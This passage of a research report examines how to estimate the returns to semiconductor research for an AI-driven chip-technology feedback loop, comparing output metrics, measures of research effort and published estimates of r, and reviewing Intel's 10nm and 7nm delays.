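The estimate of r also depends on the period measured. The 90 percent confidence interval for price-performance growth runs from 36 to 66 percent a year, which puts r between 4.5 and 7.5 before accounting for uncertainty about research effort. Within those three years, price-performance grew at only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300. The first part alone gives an r of 0.9 and the second about 10, so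 any estimate has to cover several generations of chips.

### Which metric suits the chip-technology loop?

For the loop, the best output metric would be the amount of AI research work that a given outlay on chips can support.

The *Takeoff speeds report*, which models the transition to AI that can do all cognitive tasks, uses FLOP/s to make this conversion. An A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, supplied about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $1 an hour to rent. A common estimate for the human brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, so running the equivalent of one brain would cost about $10 an hour. On this approach, the number of AI workers per dollar grows exactly as fast as FLOP/s per dollar. The gap between 2.5-fold and 25-fold for the GB300 suggests that the approach can be badly wrong for the kind of AI that would do research.

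Transistor density is an even less direct measure of the AI research work that chips can do. High-bandwidth memory made up 63 percent of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, while logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, made up only about 13 percent, according to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026). If engineers doubled density to make the same logic die at half the price, the component bill would fall by 6 or 7 percent. They could instead use the extra transistors to double the number of calculations, but this helps only where memory and connections can keep up.

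Some newer benchmarks come close to measuring AI labour directly. Forkast reports that in one from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a rack of GB300 chips ran 91,507 AI agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second each, about 20 times as many as the H200 (an upgraded H100). *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) finds that capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw computing power did about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. If price-performance rose by 49 percent at the same time, agentic work per dollar rose about 2.6-fold, and r on this metric would be about 14.

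That figure should carry little weight for now. It rests on one year, in which buyers were switching from systems that connect chips in groups of eight to systems that connect them in groups of 72. Designers may not find such a large step every year. The gain is also specific to inference. Vera Rubin delivers more than ten times as much agentic work per watt as the previous generation, but at most twice the performance in training, according to *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026). AI researchers who needed to train many models for their experiments would benefit much less than the inference figures imply.

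It also matters what the work is divided by. Work per chip is misleading because chips have become bigger and more expensive, which is why the GB300 does 200 times as much work as the P100 per chip but only 37 times as much per dollar. Work per dollar of selling price is better, and is the right measure for an AI company with a fixed budget. But the chip-technology loop takes the number of factories as given. If Nvidia halved its margin, AI companies could afford more chips, but the factories would not produce any more. For this loop, the denominator should be production cost, with the prices of wafers, memory and other inputs held constant.

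Nobody has published a long time series of how much AI research work chips can do per dollar of production cost. The closest substitute with a usable record is price-performance corrected for number formats, which gives an r of about 6 at the historical growth rate of research. Falling margins would make this estimate too high, while improvements in memory and interconnect that FLOP/s doesn't capture would make it too low, perhaps by a lot.

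## What should count as research effort?

All the values of r in the last section assume that research effort grew by 6.8 percent a year. If the true rate was 10 percent, the Moore's law estimate of r falls from 5.1 to 3.5. The 6.8 percent figure depends on the unit economists use to measure research and on whose research they include, and neither choice is obvious.

### Headcount, dollars and wages

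The simplest measure of research effort is the number of people doing research, or the hours they work. But this leaves out laboratories and machines, and it counts a technician and a star engineer equally. Research spending adjusted for consumer prices includes the machines, but it counts a pay rise above inflation as extra research. Dividing spending by wages instead, as the Moore's law estimate does, removes the effect of pay rises.

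*Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk) reports all three measures for the whole US economy from 1968 to 2014.

| Measure of research | Growth per year | Approximate rise, 1968–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked in research occupations | 2.1% | 2.6-fold |
| Spending divided by research wages | 2.5% | 3.0-fold |
| Spending adjusted for inflation | 3.3% | 4.5-fold |

For the same technology over the same period, r would be about 1.6 times as high if research effort were measured in hours worked instead of inflation-adjusted spending. The gap between the second and third rows is the growth of researchers' real pay, about 0.85 percent a year.

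The choice matters less for chips because research spending grew so much faster than pay. If real pay rose at that same 0.85 percent a year, adjusting spending for inflation instead of pay raises its growth rate from 6.8 to about 7.7 percent a year and lowers r from 5.1 to 4.6.

The country the wage data come from also matters. In its recheck of TSMC and the equipment makers, Nintil points out that the data are American, although TSMC employs most of its engineers in Taiwan and ASML employs many in the Netherlands. If pay rose more slowly in Taiwan than in the United States, TSMC's research effort grew faster than the calculation implies, and r is lower.

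The *Takeoff speeds report* uses inflation-adjusted dollars for its own estimate of r, and notes that this measure probably grows slightly faster than wage-adjusted effort. Inflation-adjusted dollars work well enough for the past, but they are awkward for future research done by AI. Suppose an AI system does the work of an engineer paid $200,000 for $20,000. A company with a fixed budget could then buy ten times as much research, yet its inflation-adjusted spending would not change. For the chip-technology loop, it is safer to measure effort in researchers and to count AI systems by the number of people whose work they do.

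### Who pays for chip research?

When Nvidia buys a finished wafer from TSMC, the price helps to pay for TSMC's research, but Nvidia records it as a production cost. When TSMC buys a machine from ASML, it records an investment. The research line in a company's accounts therefore covers mostly the work that the company did or commissioned itself. Anyone who wants the research behind an AI chip has to add up the research lines of everyone in the chain:

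- **Chip designers.** Nvidia spent 18.5 billion dollars on research in the year to January 2026, 43 percent more than the year before. A quarter of that was pay in the form of shares.
- **Foundries.** TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* give research spending of 246 billion New Taiwan dollars for 2025, up 21 percent. That is about 8 billion US dollars, less than half of Nvidia's figure.
- **Memory makers.** SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply Nvidia's memory. Samsung also makes phones and televisions, so only part of its research budget belongs in the count.
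- **Toolmakers.** ASML's research spending grew by 17 percent a year between 2016 and 2021, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*.
- **Materials and design-software companies.** Chipmakers pay for this research through the price of chemicals, wafers and software licences. The Moore's law estimate includes equipment makers but has no separate category for either group.
- **Consortia.** Chip companies share the cost of early research at organisations like imec in Belgium. In the United States, 14 companies founded SEMATECH in 1987, and the federal government paid about half of its budget in the early years. Members' fees may already be in their own research budgets, so adding a consortium's whole budget would count that money twice. The government's half is a genuine addition.
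- **Universities and governments.** They pay for much of the basic physics and materials science, and they train the researchers. Little of this spending carries a label that ties it to chips.
- **Cloud companies.** Nvidia names Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Baidu among the cloud companies whose internal teams design AI hardware. Their accounts combine chip research with research on everything else they do. Nintil left Apple out of its comparison for this reason.

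The *Takeoff speeds report* uses a figure of about 80 billion dollars for the whole industry's research spending in 2022. Nvidia and TSMC together now spend about a third of that on research.

Nvidia's research budget is clearly reported but still hard to interpret. The company had about 31,000 research employees, so it spent nearly 600,000 dollars on each. The standard method divides the budget by a graduate wage, so with a wage of, say, 100,000 dollars, it counts 185,000 effective researchers. The higher count doesn't affect r by itself, since r depends only on growth. But if Nvidia's engineers get much larger pay rises than other graduates, measured research effort will grow even if the same people are doing the same work.

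Much of the work is also not chip research, because Nvidia's research budget covers self-driving cars, computer graphics and software for AI developers too. But some chip research is left out of reported research spending. Nvidia's cash-flow statement for the same year lists 13 billion dollars paid to Groq, a company that designs chips for running AI models, as an investment. Adding the 13 billion to research spending would also be a mistake, because the price of a company reflects the profits a buyer expects, not what its research cost.

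Research spending has grown at very different rates across the layers. Between 2016 and 2021, it grew by 19 percent a year at Nvidia and only 4 to 5 percent at TSMC, after inflation. If chips improved by 35 percent a year, attributing all of that to Nvidia's research gives an r of 1.8, and attributing it all to TSMC's gives about 8. Neither number means much, because each credits one company with the work of the whole chain. TSMC's research spending may also understate the growth in its research effort, since its capital spending grew much faster and engineers learn a lot about a process by running it in a factory.

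### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's leading chips, is the clearest case of research that a chipmaker's accounts miss. It uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres in the previous generation of machines. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin.

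Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented early images made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in 1986. In 1997 Intel and several other chipmakers set up EUV LLC, which paid three US national laboratories to develop the method further. ASML spent the following two decades turning it into a product, with mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to contribute about 1.4 billion euros to ASML's research. Chipmakers began to use EUV for large-scale production only around 2019.

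Most of this history appears in TSMC's accounts as purchases of very expensive machines. Someone who compared only TSMC's own research with the density of its chips would wrongly conclude that its engineers became much more productive around 2019. Adding ASML's research corrects much of this error but still leaves out the work of NTT and the national laboratories. The 2012 agreement also creates a risk of double counting, because the same euros could appear in the research budgets of both ASML and its customers.

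EUV also shows how long the delay between research and results can be. An estimate that stops in 2014 includes decades of spending on EUV research but none of the benefits. The resulting bias is smaller than it looks, because the estimate also leaves out research done before 1971 that benefited the chips of the 1970s. If research grows steadily and the delay stays the same, effort grows at the same rate whether economists count it when companies pay for it or when it produces results, so r doesn't change. It would change if delays have become longer. EUV is some evidence that they have, but one example can't establish it.

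### How much of the surrounding research belongs in the count?

Chips also depend on research outside the chip industry. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes broader and narrower ways to count research effort. Its main definition counts the 80 billion dollars spent on semiconductor research. A broader one counts all research on computing and electronics, which is about a fifth of the world's research spending, or some 400 billion dollars. A narrower one would count only the design of AI chips, on which companies spent perhaps a few billion dollars a year at the start of the decade, by the report's guess.

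The report argues that the right bucket depends on the time horizon. Over a few years, designers can make existing process nodes work better for AI, and most of the relevant work is in the small bucket. Over several decades, progress may require entirely new kinds of computer, which are likely to draw on research in the large bucket.

The parameter r compares growth rates, so counting 400 billion dollars of research instead of 80 billion leaves it unchanged if the larger total was always five times the smaller one. Both totals would then have doubled equally often. The same holds for any undercount that stays proportional, including one that omits suppliers, universities and government laboratories.

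An undercount that changes over time does affect r. Suppose the data covered 80 percent of the relevant research in 1971 but only 50 percent in 2014, because companies had moved more of the work to suppliers outside the sample. Total effort would then have grown 7.9 percent a year, 1.1 percentage points faster than measured effort, and r would be 4.4. If coverage had instead risen from 50 to 80 percent, total effort would have grown 5.7 percent a year and r would be 6.1.

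The share of research that the data covers could plausibly have fallen or risen over time. Specialised suppliers do far more of the work than they did in 1971, but the data may also miss more of the early research, as Bloom and colleagues warned. Even these large changes in coverage change r by about 1, which is less than many of the differences between output metrics.

How broadly we define research matters more for predicting future progress. The *Takeoff speeds report* caps research spending on hardware at 3 percent of world output, or about 2.5 trillion dollars. Spending could grow about 31-fold before reaching that cap if it starts at 80 billion dollars, but only about sixfold if it starts at 400 billion. If chip progress depends on the broader category of research, AI systems that replaced every researcher at the chip companies would do only a fifth of the relevant research.

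### Has the average researcher become less able?

Even a complete count of researchers could mislead if their average ability has changed. When a field expands, it may have to hire people who are less suited to research than those already there. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017.

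They can't observe ability, so they infer it from earnings. In their model, people differ in how much they would gain from college and in how good they would be at research and at other graduate jobs, and they choose accordingly. The result depends on two patterns in the data. Earnings among researchers and other graduates became more unequal as more people went to college, which is consistent with the new graduates being less able than earlier ones. People who left research had also earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than the average researcher.

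Most of the estimated decline comes from the expansion of college education. The choice between research and other graduate jobs slightly raised the average, because researchers became a smaller share of all graduates.

A decline in researchers' ability makes research look less productive even if ideas are no harder to find, so ignoring it understates r. A fall of 49 percent over 57 years is about 1.2 percent a year. If chip researchers followed the same trend, effort adjusted for ability grew by 5.6 percent a year instead of 6.8, and r rises from 5.1 to about 6.2.

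One objection is that dividing spending by wages should already account for differences in researchers' ability, because companies pay less able researchers less, so hiring them adds less to spending. Nintil finds this argument fairly convincing for chip companies, where competition should keep pay close to productivity, but less so for universities.

Dividing research spending by the average graduate wage is a flawed way to measure research effort because graduates have also changed. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers at 50,000 dollars each. Later, the price of a given amount of ability has doubled, but the average graduate is only half as able, so graduates still earn 50,000 dollars. If the company now employs 3,000 of them, its spending has tripled and the method reports three times as many effective researchers, but the company has only 1.5 times as much research ability as before.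 The method corrects for researchers becoming less able relative to other graduates, but not for graduates in general becoming less able, which is the effect Ekerdt and Wu find to be large.

In a later appendix, Ekerdt and Wu add two kinds of evidence that do not rely on earnings. Scientists and engineers in a later generation had lower and more varied scores on a standard aptitude test than those in an earlier one, while other workers showed no such change. Ekerdt and Wu also compared citations to patents from the first ten years of inventors' careers. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who first patented in the 1980s, after controlling for the year of the patent.

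Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge another possible explanation for the patent result. As knowledge accumulates, new inventors have more to learn before they can contribute, so they may achieve less early in their careers without being any less able. In that case the decline is part of what makes ideas harder to find, and economists should leave it in β instead of correcting for it.

An average for all US researchers also may not describe the chip industry well, since the industry recruits worldwide. Nvidia can probably be more selective now than when it was a small maker of graphics cards. An r of 6.2 is therefore a reasonable upper estimate of this effect, but it does not replace 5.1.

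The ability-adjusted value would be more relevant for the chip-technology loop. Ekerdt and Wu call the decline in average researcher ability a transitional source of diminishing returns, because it ends when the share of people working in research stops rising. It might not arise with AI researchers, since a company can run a million copies of a model that are all equally able.

### Machines as a separate input

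Every measure so far has added people and machines into one number. Growiec and colleagues object that research needs both, and that one can't easily replace the other. They estimate the US stock of research capital, meaning the accumulated value of past research investment, assuming it loses 15 percent of its value each year. This stock grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1968 and 2014, while hours worked grew by 2.1 percent.

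Growiec and colleagues then estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and capital, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At 1, extra researchers can always make up for missing equipment, though with diminishing effect. At 0, the two work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks. Their estimate is 0.7 to 0.8. They conclude that ideas need more sophisticated equipment, which has been in short supply, and have not simply become harder to find.

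The difference between an elasticity of 0.75 and an elasticity of 1 has large consequences when only one input grows. Suppose that researchers and equipment start out equally important, and the number of researchers rises tenfold with the same equipment. With an elasticity of 1, research output rises 3.2-fold, and adding more researchers would keep raising it without limit. With an elasticity of 0.75, it rises 2.5-fold, and no number of researchers could raise it more than eightfold. The ceiling is about fivefold at 0.7 and sixteenfold at 0.8.

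These estimates may not apply to chips. Growiec and colleagues measure output by patent applications, and their research occupations include dentists and pharmacists. But equipment seems to matter at least as much in chip research as it does elsewhere. Engineers have to run wafers through machines to develop a new process, and adding people doesn't reduce the factory time each trial takes.

Computing is a special case because chip progress makes this research input cheaper. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* lists $27 billion of multi-year agreements for cloud services to support its research, more than its research expense for the year. Dividing such spending by wages understates the growth of research effort, because each dollar buys far more computing than it used to. If a tenth of a research budget goes on computing, and computing per dollar grows at a continuous rate of 40 percent a year,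 measuring the amount of computing instead of the spending on it adds about 4 percentage points to the growth of effort and lowers r from 5.1 to about 3.2.

Both values are valid, but they measure different things. The 5.1 figure includes the benefit of better computers for chip designers in the return to research, while the 3.2 figure counts those computers as an input. A forecast that uses 5.1 and then adds a separate boost from cheaper simulation would count the same benefit twice.

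Laboratories and test factories are a more serious problem for the loop. In the historical data, they grew along with the number of researchers, so an r of 5 describes what happens when both expand. AI could multiply the researchers within months, but the facilities would take years to build. Until the facilities caught up, the return to the extra researchers would be lower than any of these estimates of r implies.

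## What values have been estimated for hardware returns?

Published values of r for chips range from 1.8 to 7.1, and most are close to 5. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because nearly all the values are based on research budgets that Bloom and colleagues collected, and three of the eight reuse an earlier value instead of measuring returns again.

The direct calculations come from Bloom and colleagues and from Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. Three later works start from these values: the Forethought note by Davidson and colleagues; *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy; and the 2026 growth model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

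| Source | Data | Period | Method | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | Transistors per chip; effective researchers | 1971–2014 | Growth of output divided by growth of annual effort | 5.1 |
| *Takeoff speeds report* | Computations per dollar; inflation-adjusted research spending | 1970–2018 | Growth of output divided by growth of cumulative spending | 6.7 |
| *Takeoff speeds report* | Same | 1970–2008 | Same | 7.1 |
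| *Takeoff speeds report* | Same | 2008–2018 | Same | 4.3 |
| *Takeoff speeds report* | Same, for graphics processors (GPUs) | 2006–2022 | Same | 5.2 |
| Davidson and colleagues | None new | – | Starts from about 5 and adjusts it for AI researchers | 4 |
| *GATE* | None new | – | Starts from 5.2 and scales it down for the effect of extra spending | 1.8 |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | None new | – | Takes the value from Bloom and colleagues | 5 |

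Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give hardware by far the highest returns in their model, compared with about 1 for software and 0.32 for the economy as a whole.

### Dividing growth in chips by growth in research

The GPU row, which *Takeoff speeds report* uses as its central estimate, takes three steps to reproduce:

1. **Output.** *Trends in GPU price-performance*, an Epoch AI study of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. That is a continuous growth rate of 28 percent a year.
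2. **Input.** The total that the semiconductor industry had ever spent on research, after inflation, grew by 5.4 percent a year, doubling about every 13 years.
3. **Division.** Dividing 28 by 5.4 gives 5.2.

Over 16 years, these rates make computations per dollar rise about 88-fold, or 6.5 doublings, while cumulative research rises only 2.4-fold, or 1.25 doublings.

The result depends on which GPUs are counted. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.95 years for top GPUs, which gives an r of 4.4, and every 2.07 years for the models that machine-learning researchers typically use, which gives 6.2. The input also covers research on every kind of chip, not just GPUs. Nvidia's research spending grew by 14 percent a year between 2005 and 2021. If all GPU research had grown that fast, r would be only 2, but GPUs also benefited from research by foundries and toolmakers, which grew more slowly.

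Using cumulative rather than annual research spending lowers the estimate. Annual spending grew by only about 4 percent a year between 2000 and 2020, so using it would give an estimate of 28 divided by 4, or 7. Cumulative spending grew faster because budgets had risen by about 10 percent a year in earlier decades, when the total was still small. Cumulative spending is the better measure if today's chips depend on all past research, as the model assumes.

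For the 1970–2018, 1970–2008 and 2008–2018 rows, Davidson measured output in computations per dollar, using figures from an earlier forecast for only the three dates that begin or end these periods. The value of 6.7 for the whole period is therefore an average of the values for its two parts, not a separate estimate. For the input, he used Bloom and colleagues' narrow count of research budgets, which includes equipment makers, and extended it beyond 2015 by assuming that recent growth continued.

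Bloom and colleagues' narrow count gives an r of 7.3, which is close to the 6.7 but does little to confirm it, because the two estimates measure both progress and research input differently. The 7.3 is 35 percent growth in transistors divided by 4.8 percent growth in annual effort. The 6.7 is 53 percent growth in computations per dollar divided by 7.9 percent growth in cumulative spending. Swapping the denominators would give 4.4 for transistors and 11 for computations per dollar.

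### Did returns fall after 2008?

*Takeoff speeds report* estimates that r was 7.1 before 2008 and 4.3 afterwards. Growth in computations per dollar slowed from 61 to 23 percent a year, while growth in cumulative research slowed from 8.5 to 5.4 percent. If r had stayed at 7.1, the slowdown in research would have reduced growth in computations per dollar only to 38 percent a year. Over ten years, computations per dollar would then have increased about 46-fold, rather than the actual tenfold.

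Slower growth in research therefore accounts for about three fifths of the slowdown. A real fall in returns could explain the rest, and the end of Dennard scaling around 2007 is an obvious possible cause.

Some of the apparent fall in r may come from how the method counts research done before 1970. The growth rate of a cumulative total depends heavily on its starting level. If the total in 1970 was half as large, and later spending was the same, cumulative research grew by 10.3 percent a year up to 2008, and r for that period is 5.9. The value for 2008–2018 hardly changes, because by then the pre-1970 research made up a tiny part of the total.

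Davidson describes the numbers in this part of his work as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He says r could return to its higher long-run value or already be below 5.2. In his model, r falls towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

### Adjusting r for AI researchers

The estimates so far describe an industry that expanded its staff, laboratories and factories together. Davidson and colleagues want to isolate the return to AI thinking, so they adjust the value from 5 to 3, then to 6, then to 4. They call their text a rough research note and did not estimate any of these adjustments from chip data.

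They assume that human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs to chip research, and equipment and other inputs the rest. If AI doubles only the thinking, research output rises by a factor of 2^0.6, so r falls to 60 percent of its value, from 5 to 3. They give no source for the 60 percent. With a share of 40 percent, r would be 2, and with 80 percent it would be 4.

This step is in the right direction but probably too small for a large, sudden increase in AI researchers. The share stays at 60 percent only if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and equipment is 1, but Growiec and colleagues estimated 0.7 to 0.8 for US research in general. At an elasticity of 0.75, a tenfold increase in researchers with the same equipment reduces the effective share to 41 percent and r to about 2. A hundredfold increase reduces r to about 1.2.

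**Better chips also produce more capable models, which raises the estimate from 3 to 6.** An AI company with better chips can run more copies of a model, and it can also train a larger model for the same money. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate from the *Takeoff speeds report* that doubling the size of a training run multiplies the work a model does per computation by two to four. They use the lower figure, so doubling chip performance allows twice as many computations, each doing twice as much work. Each doubling of chip performance therefore counts as two doublings of AI research work.

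This step makes sense for the chip-technology loop, where the useful output is research work rather than FLOP/s. But it measures the return to training larger models, not the return to chip research, and its evidence is indirect. Davidson drew on correlations between brain size, IQ and people's output, and on how much less runtime computation larger AI models need to match smaller ones. r stays at 3 if there is no gain in ability and rises to 9 with the upper figure. The gain also arrives later than the saving on running costs, because a company first has to train a new model on the new chips.

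The note lowers r from 6 to 4 because the easier improvements run out. This step needs more justification than the note gives, because the model already accounts for improvements getting harder to find. With r fixed at 6, each doubling of performance takes 12 percent more research than the last. Lowering r means that the difficulty rises faster than before. That may have happened after 2008, but the starting value of 5 comes from recent data and already reflects it. The cut therefore has to represent a future decline in r.

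The right size for that decline depends on how far chips are from their limits. *GATE* assumes by default that computations per dollar can rise another 100,000-fold (about 17 doublings) with current chip technology, and it allows values from 1,000-fold to 10-million-fold. If the default is right, a cut of a third looks too large for the next few doublings and far too small for the last few.

After reaching an estimate of 4 for r, Davidson and colleagues allow for a further reduction because some experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. They don't state the size of this reduction, but they judge that r would still be comfortably above 1. The reduction partly repeats the previous step.

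These assumptions are multiplied together, so small changes to them matter. The value of r is 1.3 with a 40 percent share for thinking, no gain from more capable models and the full cut for depletion, but 12 with an 80 percent share, the larger gain from more capable models and no cut for depletion.

### Two definitions of r

*Takeoff speeds report* and Erdil and colleagues define r slightly differently, which can cause confusion when λ is below 1. Erdil and colleagues solve the idea production function for the level of technology. Once technology has come a long way from its starting point, the solution is approximately

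$$A^{\beta} = \beta\theta \int S^{\lambda}\,dt$$

The integral adds up research effort over time, after discounting each year's effort for duplication. Raising both sides to the power 1/β shows that technology is proportional to this total raised to the power 1/β. Davidson calls this exponent r and writes it as 1/(1 − φ), where φ = 1 − β.

When growth is steady, the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort equals λ/β. Erdil and colleagues call this ratio r, while Davidson uses r for 1/β. The two definitions agree when λ = 1. If λ = 0.4, a measured ratio of 5.2 means that r is 5.2 by Erdil and colleagues' definition and 13 by Davidson's.

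λ still affects how quickly chips respond to a research boom. Suppose research spending began to grow by 17 percent a year, the rate Davidson expects once companies and governments recognise how valuable AI will be. With a ratio of 5.2, computations per dollar would eventually grow by 88 percent a year whatever the value of λ. Growth would rise from 28 percent to 44 percent, half the eventual rate, in four or five years if λ = 1 and in about 11 years if λ = 0.4.

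Combining the two parameters from different sources can distort their ratio, as *GATE* shows. It takes λ = 0.4 from Erdil and colleagues' study of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and divides it by Davidson's λ/β ratio of 5.2 to get β = 0.077. It then multiplies λ by 0.35, on the grounds that extra money buys a less than proportional increase in research labour, but leaves β unchanged. This reduces λ to 0.14 and the ratio to 1.8.

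Lowering Davidson's ratio from 5.2 to 1.8 is probably a mistake, because Davidson had already measured research in dollars. Cumulative spending has historically grown 5.4 percent a year. With a ratio of 1.8, that would support long-run growth in computations per dollar of only about 10 percent a year, not the 28 percent Davidson used to calculate 5.2. The lower value might suit a sudden increase in budgets that mostly raised the salaries of scarce engineers, but a company that ran more AI researchers would not face that problem. The 1.8 is therefore not independent evidence of low returns.

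Other fields offer little help in choosing λ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from patents and national data, none of them specific to chips. The exponent on research effort ranges from 0.10 to 0.85, and the exponent on existing ideas, which corresponds to φ, ranges from 0.02 to 1.44. A φ above 1 would mean that progress makes further progress easier, so the studies disagree even on whether ideas get harder to find.

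### Would the ratio look the same if research mattered less?

Dividing two growth rates gives a value of r whether or not one causes the other. If computations per dollar would have grown 28 percent a year regardless of how much the industry spent, the calculation would still give 5.2.

Erdil and colleagues tested for this problem in Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy. Productivity and research effort both rose so smoothly between 1948 and 2014 that their correlation was 0.974, so the 67 years of data were equivalent to only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that λ was zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that research as measured had no effect on productivity. They say a similar criticism applies to the other cases in Bloom and colleagues' study, including Moore's law.

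There are good reasons outside the data to believe that research matters for chips. Engineers have to develop each new process node, and EUV lithography took decades of deliberate work. The realistic worry is that the calculation counts all of the growth as the result of research, when research caused only part of it.

Production experience is one likely contributor. Factories get better at making a chip as they make more of it, by finding the causes of defects and tuning their machines. Cumulative production and cumulative research both rose smoothly over the same period, so their effects cannot be separated from the trends alone. In an invented example where cumulative production grew by 20 percent a year and each doubling cut costs by 15 percent, experience would supply nearly 5 of the 28 percentage points of growth, and r for research alone would be 4.3. AI researchers could not get that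 part of the gain by thinking harder, although they might learn more from each wafer.

Spillovers from other sciences bias estimates of r upwards in the same way. The help that chip designers already get from better computers also biases them upwards if the aim is to estimate the return to research with computing held fixed.

Causation can also run from progress to research. Companies may spend more when a technology looks promising, so budgets rise just as improvements become easier to find. Economists usually deal with this by looking for something that changed research budgets but could not have affected progress in any other way. Erdil and colleagues could not find one even for chess software, where they had much better data. In chips, a change in government funding might work, but only if the money did not also pay for factories.

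### How wide are the errors?

Erdil and colleagues call dividing growth rates the "naive" method and recommend it only for rough estimates. They compared it with statistical models that use the whole equation and allow for random variation in progress. Their cases cover software and the US economy, not chips.

| Field | r from dividing growth rates | r from the fuller model | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
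| Computer chess | 2.4 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| US productivity | 0.27 | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, assuming λ is above zero |

The ranges are 90 percent intervals. The naive value is always higher than the fuller one, though often only slightly. The four fields with ranges had very little data, so their results depend partly on assumptions that Erdil and colleagues made before looking at the data.

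The naive method has its largest error in chess, the case with the best data. Erdil and colleagues measured research by the number of tests that Stockfish's main testing platform completed each day, and progress by how much less computing Stockfish needed to play equally well. Testing grew by 23 percent a year and efficiency by 55 percent, which gives the naive value of 2.4. But the fitted parameters imply that testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year in the long run. Stockfish's efficiency began growing much faster than that, and with a λ of about 0.4 its growth slowed only gradually. The naive value overstates the return to research because it includes this temporary growth.

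The same may be true of chips, since growth in computations per dollar has also slowed. An error as large as the one for chess would reduce Davidson's 5.2 to 1.8. There is no reason to expect an error of exactly that size for chips, but a rough calculation with his data suggests that 5.2 is too high.

Suppose growth in annual research spending slowed steadily from 10 percent in 1970 to 4 percent in 2008 and then stayed there, roughly as he describes. Fitting the full equation to his three dates with λ = 1 then gives a single r of about 4 for the whole period, with no fall in 2008. With λ = 0.4, as in chess, r is about 2.6.

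Three dates are too few to test the equation. This fit also attributes the weak decade after 2008 entirely to harder research and slower growth in spending. If the end of Dennard scaling was a one-off loss, the underlying return is higher than the fitted value.

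## What do Intel's 10nm and 7nm delays show?

Intel took about five years to get from its 14nm process to volume production at 10nm, twice as long as it had planned. By then TSMC was already selling chips of similar density. The delays show that a company can spend heavily at the frontier for years and gain little, but they are weak evidence that returns fell for the whole industry. TSMC's newest process is better evidence of that, because it adds much less density than earlier ones did.

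### How the schedule slipped

Intel originally planned to start volume production at 10nm in late 2016, according to AnandTech. In July 2015, chief executive Brian Krzanich moved the date to the second half of 2017, and Intel conceded that it needed about two and a half years per process node instead of two. Krzanich described the delay as only six to nine months, according to Fortune (2020), but two more delays followed.

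| When Intel gave the date | Expected volume production at 10nm |
|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | Late 2016 |
| July 2015 | Second half of 2017 |
| Before April 2018 | Second half of 2018 |
| April 2018 | 2019 |

By April 2018 Intel was selling a few 10nm chips, but its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, was too low for volume production. Krzanich told analysts on the *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018) that engineers understood the problem but needed time to fix it. Volume production began in 2019 with laptop processors. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2020), filed that July, still gave the second half of 2021 as the date for the first 10nm desktop processor, almost five years after the original target for the process.

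In the same filing, Intel announced that its 7nm processors would be about six months late because the yield was about twelve months behind its internal target. Bob Swan, who had replaced Krzanich, blamed a "defect mode" whose cause engineers had already found, according to *Intel shares dive on continued manufacturing woes*. SiliconANGLE's *Intel's stock falls as it delays its first 7-nanometer computer chips again* (2020) reported that the first 7nm processor was now due in late 2022 or early 2023. It went on sale in December 2023, by which time Intel had renamed the process Intel 4.

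### Why 10nm was so hard to make

Intel was attempting an unusually large step at 10nm. Krzanich said the target was to fit 2.7 times as many transistors in the same area as at 14nm. The target for 14nm had been a 2.4-fold increase, and he put the usual range for other manufacturers at 1.5 to 2.0.

Larger steps were a way to keep up with Moore's law despite longer gaps between nodes. A 2.4-fold increase every two and a half years is a continuous growth rate of 35 percent a year, which matches the historical trend. Doubling at that interval would give only 28 percent.

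Intel also had to take this step without EUV lithography, which was not ready. The older machines can't print lines much less than 80 nanometres apart in one pass. To make finer patterns, engineers use multiple patterning. They split a dense pattern into sparser ones and print them one after another, or coat the sides of printed lines with a thin film and use the film as a finer pattern. Every extra pass adds steps that can cause defects, and the patterns have to line up to within a few nanometres.

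Two patterning passes can place lines as close as about 40 nanometres apart, the spacing of the finest wires in TSMC's 7nm process. Intel chose 36 nanometres for its 10nm process, just beyond what two passes can do. Krzanich said that some features needed four, five or six layers of patterning. He added that Intel "bit off a little too much", and that a 10 percent difference can matter a lot at this scale.

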